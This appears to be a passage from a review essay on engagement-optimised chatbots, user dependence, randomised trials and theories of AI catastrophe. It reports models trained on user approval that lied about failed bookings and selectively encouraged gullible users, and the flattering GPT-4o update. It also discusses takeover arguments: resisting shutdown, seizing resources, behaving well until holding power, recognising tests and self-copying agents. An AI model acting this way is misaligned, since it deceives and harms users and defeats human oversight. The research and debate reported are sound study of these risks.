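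Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) took a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it told the customer that the booking had gone through, because admitting the failure got poor ratings.

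The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-style chats gullible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed nothing unusual. Adding safety examples to the training helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Filtering out the harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began nudging customers out of wanting to travel.

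These users were programs, and the experimenters decided what those programs would reward. The training also looked only one or two turns ahead. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not noticeably increase. So the experiment supports the claim that a model can find and exploit a vulnerable minority if that minority's ratings reward it, but it is much weaker evidence about habits that form over months.

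In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later found a similar trade-off in simulated social media, where a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The absolute increase could still be small if disinformation was rare to begin with, and the simulation again involved no real people.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test Meta ran on real people. The company trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. The most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which fits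 a wider measured trend towards chatbots that encourage a relationship with the user.

People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so training for hearts also led the model to end conversations needlessly, sometimes signing off repeatedly. It asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training raises whatever the company measures, in this case hearts, and may either increase or reduce the time people spend talking to the model.

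### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user approval making a major chatbot more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, which finished rolling out on 25 April, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions.

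Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the wider evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that people in the test were more likely to come back to this version daily. OpenAI launched it. Complaints followed at once, and on 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let such concerns block a launch even when the usage numbers looked good.

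The withdrawal was incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, not just the final one. In August the company replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message was linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo.

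This is close to the loop in the theory, except that people stepped in. Staff noticed the problem before launch, users objected loudly, and the company reversed the change within days. A subtler change that brought people back a little more often without embarrassing anybody might well have stayed in place.

However, most flattery may not come from user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers had released a copy from each main stage of training. After the models had learned from example answers, but before any training on which answers people prefer, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These were small models trained on published data, not on live users' ratings, so the finding doesn't rule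 out that the thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT contributed to flattery. It does suggest that a company could release a flattering model even if it ignored its users' ratings.

### What companies earn from and what they count

Companies also compete on usefulness, and flattery can drive customers away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, stopped confiding in the chatbot and kept it for practical tasks. Similarly, Chai found that reducing unsatisfactory replies improved retention more than prolonging the chat did. But competition doesn't reliably favour the healthier product. The people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model, and the October message gave pressure from a rival as the reason for urgency.

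Flat subscriptions give a company little reason to want long sessions, but OpenAI now also sells ads in ChatGPT. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) recounts that in October 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" and said that ads somewhat misalign a company's incentives with its users'. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says ads appear on the free tier and the cheap Go plan, but not on Plus or Pro. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, so a free user who stays longer may now earn OpenAI more.

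OpenAI has promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Reece (2026) quotes this promise in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT* and doubts that it will be easy to keep once ads bring in money. The promise covers time spent but not return visits, which the company does watch. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the aim was "healthy engagement", and that people coming back shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people can also come back out of habit. A habit of checking ChatGPT twenty times a day for a minute each time would be consistent with the promise and still count as success when measured by return visits.

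People can use AI heavily without being dependent on it. A programmer who works with a chatbot six hours a day may benefit from every hour, and would stop if she changed jobs. Someone else may spend forty minutes a night with a companion chatbot, wish he didn't, and fail every time he tries to quit. A company that looked only at usage time would worry more about the programmer. To tell the two apart, it would have to ask users some weeks later whether they were glad they had spent the time and whether they had tried to cut down. It would then have to give those answers more weight in training than thumbs-up ratings.

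## Theory: sudden takeover, accumulated damage and gradual loss of influence

Training AI for engagement could leave millions of people with a habit they regret, but most theories of how AI could ruin a whole society don't start from habit-forming use. In the best-known theory, a machine pursues its goal too well, whether or not anyone is attached to the machine.

### The argument for a sudden takeover

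Eliezer Yudkowsky first explored the idea informally, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a systematic argument of it, according to Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. It runs roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that plan and act better than humans do in most fields.
2. Such a system could have almost any goal, because skill at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. So a very capable system may have a goal its developers never intended.
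3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and energy, and harder to reach after a shutdown. Systems with quite different goals would therefore have the same reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. A sufficiently capable system could do both, even if people resisted.
5. So such a system could permanently take control from humanity, or kill everyone, without any malice.

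Bostrom imagines an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, then use their bodies as raw material. Kasirzadeh explains that this could happen fast because extra computers make the system more capable, which helps it get still more computers. She sees no limit on this growth like the shortage of prey that eventually limits predators. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, thinks a system might not need to surpass people at everything, since extreme ability in a few areas could be enough.

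Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. Taken strictly, this definition excludes ruin by many small steps. But existential catastrophe has no settled definition, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Bostrom allowed for gradual catastrophe in 2002, when he described a future in which evolutionary pressures slowly erode human potential or values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes that passage.

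The second premise establishes only that a capable system could have a bad goal, not how often training would produce one. Small cases do occur, such as the model that Williams and colleagues trained on approval, which learned to tell customers that failed bookings had gone through, something nobody wanted. The third premise is also insufficient, because a system with a reason to seize power may still decide not to risk it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that the usual arguments need a system so keen on power that it takes the gamble and so capable that it wins. Developers might avoid building insatiable agents because agents with limited aims are more predictable and therefore more useful. People would also have their own AI tools to fight back with.

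### Slow adoption as a defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they doubt that people will give AI systems power to match. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

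"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Electric power barely registered in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and their work to benefit from it. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, one widely sold hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases on the wards. On this view, society has time to limit what AI systems may do, monitor them and install automatic cut-offs.

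Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine how much to prepare, because if deflecting an asteroid took ten years, waiting for a better measurement could be a serious mistake.

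The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow adoption and the idea that speculative risks can be set aside. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Giving AI systems more responsibility in stages also has a weakness, because a power-seeking system would have a reason to behave well until it had some power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that AI tools and inspection of a model's internals can help solve. They may be right, but Bengio and colleagues found that models often recognise tests, which suggests that engineers haven't solved it yet.

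In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of an AI agent that has copied itself to rented servers. Slow adoption is therefore a much better argument against sudden mass unemployment than against a takeover. Stopping the agent would depend on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals and power companies, for instance, would need to have found and fixed the weaknesses in their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's efforts to build resilience so far underwhelming, so the safety they expect depends partly on work that still has to be done.

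Slow adoption offers even less protection against habit-forming products. ChatGPT gained its enormous audience within four years, and its spread didn't depend on rebuilding factories. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is an awkward case for their view, because its harms are hard to attribute, the research is contested and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to present the same difficulties. They also consider inequality, lost trust and other widespread harms more important than takeover, though they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for these harms too.

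### How smaller harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh thinks accumulated damage from AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another, and illustrates this accumulative pathway with a story set in 2040.

| Step | What happens | In the 2040 story |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | AI systems cause separate, limited harms | Deepfakes, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and job losses |
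| Spread | Harm in one area reaches others connected to it | Criminals link the hacked devices into networks that attack power grids |
| Amplification | Harms feed one another | Automated trading systems react to each other and magnify market swings |
| Threshold | Society can no longer correct itself | People cannot agree on basic facts or trust their institutions |
| Trigger | One more shock starts an irreversible collapse | A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents |

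By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. These figures are part of the story, not forecasts. After the blackout, markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it hard to cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario ends as suddenly as a takeover, but the cause is different. Several ordinary failures leave the world unable to absorb an attack, and no single AI system tries to take control. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the scenario still depends on attackers.

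The argument's last step, that a collapse would be permanent, is its least supported. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but governments, markets and supply chains survived it, so it is much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

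### How people could lose influence without a collapse

In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and none of them could run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there, but AI could remove it. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a blackout nor an AI system that plots.

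In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working, and companies decide what to produce based on what people buy. If AI systems do the work, much of that money no longer goes to workers. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a faster rival, so even reluctant managers have reason to delegate decisions to AI. People might still live comfortably on public payments while having little say in what the economy is for, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

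Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Such a state could also replace police officers with machines that wouldn't disobey orders.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs needed people to hold and spread them, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out. AI systems can already write songs, stories and arguments, and may eventually pass ideas among themselves. A harmful ideology could then outlast the people it harmed, or change faster than people could learn to resist it.

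People would presumably notice some of this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy in one area can reduce people's influence in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their work. Companies can also use money to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

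The argument is weakest on how much of people's influence comes from their labour. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while AI systems advise on, draft and carry out laws, leaving voters with less and less to decide.

Evidence from today's job market is not enough to settle the question. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that a critic who agrees with them about jobs points to rising wages, even in occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI. But in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages also rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. Some of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose would provide better evidence, such as the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems.

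### Several crises at once

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, sets aside most of the takeover argument's assumptions. He assumes instead that many people and institutions still share power, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent is insatiable. He argues that catastrophe is still plausible if AI causes several harms that make one another much worse, a situation he calls a polycrisis.

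Bales's main mechanism is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private clinics and gated housing notice less of the damage and have less reason to fix it. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. From there, he sees three routes to an existential catastrophe: a few people or states could gain lasting control, AI systems could end up making most decisions with nobody in charge, or an AI system could seize power from a society too weak to stop it.

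He compares his method to NASA engineers asking how a mission might fail, and claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out most helpful interactions, although he mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to stricter rules that prevent other harms. He therefore doesn't establish whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

### From dependent users to a failing society

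Habit and dependence play a small part in these theories. They play none in the takeover argument, since a system could seize power from people who neither used it habitually nor depended on it. Bales leaves habit and dependence out of his list of harms and mentions lost human skills only as one reason people might struggle to regain control.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many people have AI companions, but the damage comes from manipulation. An assistant can pressure someone for months and adjust to each response. A person who depended on it would be easier to manipulate, though someone would still have to use the assistant for that purpose or its developers would have to train it carelessly.

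Kulveit and colleagues give dependence the largest role. AI companies can offer everyone a friend with unlimited patience, which few people have now. The researchers expect companies to get better at finding and exploiting psychological weaknesses, as they already have with social media feeds. Yet the researchers write that a world full of AI companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people who get their news, advice and affection through AI systems would be less able to steer their own culture.

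Widespread dependence among users does not by itself mean that a society is collapsing. In 1950, smoking was killing many British men, but Britain's courts and factories still worked, and the country had recently founded the National Health Service.

Dependence on chatbots could bring down institutions only if it damaged something other people rely on, such as judgement at work or the willingness to check a rumour, and not only the user's own happiness. It would have to affect a great many people at once, or a smaller number in critical jobs, so that others could not make up for them. That is more likely if they all consult the same two or three models and pick up the same mistakes. Schools, employers and regulators would then have to fail to respond. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe also requires a shock that arrives before society recovers, while Kulveit and colleagues' requires a loss of influence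 that people can't reverse. Evidence that individual users are lonely or hooked is relevant only to the start of this long chain of events.

Habit-forming AI may also raise the risk of catastrophe more directly, through politics, without any decline in users' judgement. People who love a product will defend it, as OpenAI found when some users complained about losing GPT-4o. Kulveit and colleagues mention people who are already trying to reduce the stigma attached to romantic relationships with AI. If millions of such users voted against anyone who proposed limits, they could block rules for AI systems far more dangerous than the one they were fond of.

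### Resistance and correction

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that people in the gradual scenarios hardly do anything. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only feedback that worsens the harm and leave out feedback that slows it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on AI, and activists have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He also thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

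He adds that people may react before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society that people cause because they expect transformative AI soon. A widely believed prediction of disaster could prevent the disaster, or at least change its course.

Jedlička thinks companion chatbots could divide people. Some users would grow attached and become what he calls "AI-loyalists". Others would feel restricted by the machine and push back, a response psychologists call reactance. Dependence might therefore create opponents of AI as well as defenders.

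His criticism is partly fair, but the scenarios leave out less than he suggests. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative pathway zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, and she claims that recovery becomes harder as damage builds up. In her account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest and revolution, but they expect a state with advanced AI to predict unrest and shut it down. Resistance fails in both works, but neither gives much reason to think it would fail every time.

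Jedlička's examples also don't show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Conflict can also do damage itself, and Bales counts unrest among the things that weaken a state. History gives good reason to expect interruptions and reversals, but it doesn't show what the final outcome would be. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that an AI system might attempt a takeover whatever the public was doing.

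### How slow harm could help a takeover

The theories describe different causes, and more than one could operate at once. Bales argues that a society in polycrisis would be easier to take over. If companies and ministries had already handed most of their decisions to AI systems, a system would need less ability to seize the rest. A weaker tendency to seek power could also be enough to lead it to try, because the attempt would be less risky. People would also be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response.

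Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI system attempts a takeover and a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, which makes the overall risk 1%. If years of slow damage doubled both probabilities, the overall risk would rise to 4%. Three-quarters of that risk would be due to harms that could not have ended civilisation by themselves.

A sudden failure can also affect the course of gradual harm. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a plunge in share prices, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. A frightening but limited AI failure might similarly make governments examine how much they have come to rely on AI.

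Whether dependence on AI makes a takeover easier depends largely on who is dependent. If the engineers who run a power grid lost skill through working with AI, as the doctors looking for tumours did, they might be unable to operate the grid by hand when they had to cut off a rogue agent. A teenager's attachment to a companion chatbot would do far less to make a takeover easier, even if it affected her badly.

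## Randomised experiments on feeds, companion chatbots and learning

Researchers can test whether a product creates dependence by giving it to some people and not others, or by paying some of its users to stop. Economists have run such experiments on social media for years. Experiments on chatbots are newer, and most have lasted a month or less.

### Paying people to use social media less

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone owners and paid a random group of them to spend less time on apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for three weeks. During the payments, the group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, its use was still 19 minutes a day below the comparison group's, which suggests that some of the earlier use had been habit. Other participants got a tool for limiting their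 own future screen time, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, which suggests that they wanted to scroll less than they did. From these results and an economic model, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that poor self-control accounts for 31% of social media use.

Giving up social media makes people slightly happier on average. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day and raised their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment before the 2020 American election, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), found smaller gains of 0.06 for people who left Facebook for six weeks and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. A gain of 0.06 would move someone ranked in the middle of 100 people up about two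 places. Some individuals may have gained far more. The experiments may also have missed the most dependent users, because people who won't quit for the money offered don't take part.

Other researchers left people on the platforms and changed the feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about two points out of 100. Ranking can therefore increase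 use and affect feelings, but neither experiment measured whether anyone struggled to stop using the apps.

### Separating wanting from liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can still feel driven to play slot machines after he stops enjoying them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot could begin to separate wanting from liking in the same way.

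The researchers varied how far the chatbot behaved as if it were forming a relationship. They called a chatbot relationship-seeking if it joked, showed a personality, claimed feelings and experiences it had not had, and gradually told the user more about itself. A relationship-avoiding chatbot was formal and cold. They controlled this behaviour by altering the model's internal calculations. Written instructions would have been simpler, but a participant could have undone them by asking the chatbot to change its manner.

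A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with a warm and a distant answer to the same message. Adding v to the model's numbers at one middle layer made the warm answers more likely, and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The researchers varied the dose by multiplying v by λ, which was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model barely changed, while models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

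The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. They talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomised the dose, whether participants discussed their personal lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot after each session and answered questions about attachment once a week.

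| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Average difference, relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Little change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer chatbots |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer chatbots |
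| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end, adjusted for answers at the start | Not tracked weekly |

The warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank about half because people tired of them and half because people grew to like the cold ones. A company that compared the two in a single session would pick the warm version and overestimate how much its users would prefer it a month later. Ratings collected after one conversation, which are the usual data for training, have the same weakness.

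Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5), and people reacted less well to the full dose. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues observe that a larger dose of most drugs typically deepens dependence.

Participants' sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week across the trial, but most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot for good. Some of it may have been a reaction to the ending, like the sadness people can feel when a good television series finishes, rather than a craving that had grown day by day.

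The researchers also measured attachment by what people did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high as in a separate trial of 1,506 people who had met the chatbot only once. But people who had used warm chatbots were not, on average, significantly more likely to say goodbye than those who had used cold ones.

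### The 23% who wanted more and liked less

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, using the daily ratings for liking and the weekly sadness question for wanting. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, the combination that resembles early dependence.

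That 23% includes people from every group in the trial, even those who discussed tax policy with the coldest chatbot, so it is not the share of companion chatbot users who become dependent. "Wanting" was also measured by a single question, which each participant answered four times, about whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The method sorted people by the direction of change, so someone whose sadness rose slightly while their liking fell slightly would be grouped with someone who had become badly attached.

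The comparison between groups is more informative. The number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to show the harm, was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones. That is a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points (1 divided by 23). Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking chatbots and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones.

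Combining a warm chatbot with personal conversations, as a companion app does, had a larger effect than warmth alone. Compared with discussing policy with a cold chatbot, the number needed to harm was 11, a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. The statistical evidence was also stronger (p = 0.002, against 0.025 for warmth alone, both from one-sided tests). Harm was measured by a pattern of answers to a questionnaire, not by a diagnosis of addiction.

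The trial found no measurable effect of relationship-seeking on wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. A large average effect over a month is therefore unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this improvement shrank over the weeks.

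The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. Participants who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the feelings group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, because the policy group seemed to improve compared with people who had used the chatbot once, while the feelings group stayed level. This explanation is tentative because participants weren't randomly assigned between the month-long and single-use trials. If people do benefit more from discussing policy, that would be awkward for companies that promote chatbots as emotional support.

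### Chatbots are becoming more relationship-seeking

To find out how ordinary chatbots behave, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the trial's chatbot at a λ of about 0.28, partway between the unaltered model and the setting that produced the most attachment.

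The trend is evidence of what developers release, but not of why they release it, since companies could be responding to what users ask for. The prompts came from material the researchers wrote to test relationship-seeking, so everyday requests might produce less of that behaviour. Companies can also change direction between models, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5.

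A more important limit for studying dependence is that the researchers paid participants for fixed sessions of five to ten minutes, so participants couldn't keep talking for as long as they wanted. The experiment could detect feelings that might lead to compulsive use, but not compulsive use itself. The model was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a more capable chatbot might hold people's interest for longer.

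### Trials in which people could talk for longer

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants could talk for longer than five minutes if they wished. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though one person averaged nearly 28.

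The expressive voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Its effects on wellbeing are harder to establish. After adjusting for time spent, the March 2025 analysis associated both voices with less loneliness and dependence than text. But the voices had changed how long people talked, so this adjustment partly undid the random assignment. The October revision reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

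The trial's best-known result is that heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. This is a correlation, because nobody had assigned them to talk for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that led someone to use ChatGPT every evening. Fang was wary of readers concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

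In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did after one week and after two, but not at the end.

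Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued, and 65 people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing for at least a while, including 26 who said they were still playing. In the Replika group, 14 had kept using the chatbot, including six who said they were still using it. By this measure, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

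The result is good evidence that most people who try a companion chatbot because a researcher asked them to can stop using it. It is much weaker evidence about people who download one because they're lonely, and the trial can't show whether any of the six who kept talking to Replika wanted to stop but couldn't.

The trial was also too small to rule out modest harm. With about 77 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was around 0.45 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the benefit of leaving Facebook, would take roughly 4,400 people in each group, far more than in any chatbot trial described here.

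Some trials have found benefits. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews experiments, including his own, in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger and better than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up. In another experiment, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow human. The people in the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. For someone with nobody to text, though, the relevant comparison may be between texting a chatbot and not texting at all.

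### Flattering chatbots

The experiments on flattery produced larger effects than those on warmth, at least in the short term. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster about half the time.

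The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned either a chatbot that tended to endorse them or one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

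In a separate experiment, making the tone friendlier or more machine-like did not significantly change these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human had written the advice. Changing a chatbot's tone or labelling it as AI may therefore do little to protect users. But tone and flattery are hard to separate in practice. When Kirk and colleagues increased relationship-seeking in their model, its score on a sycophancy test also rose, from 37% at the lowest setting they tested to 89% at the highest. Their participants may have found the model appealing partly because it agreed with them.

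According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people who got flattering answers rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the title refers to these effects, which is a weaker sense than being unable to stop.

The experiment compared a chatbot that agreed with participants to one that disagreed, and had no group that thought about the quarrel alone. So the flattering chatbot may have hardened people's views, or the other one may have softened them. Some participants were presumably right about their quarrels and had no reason to apologise. But a chatbot that endorses nearly everyone only repeats users' own side of the story, so it can't help them find out whether they are right.

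### Chatbots that make it harder to leave

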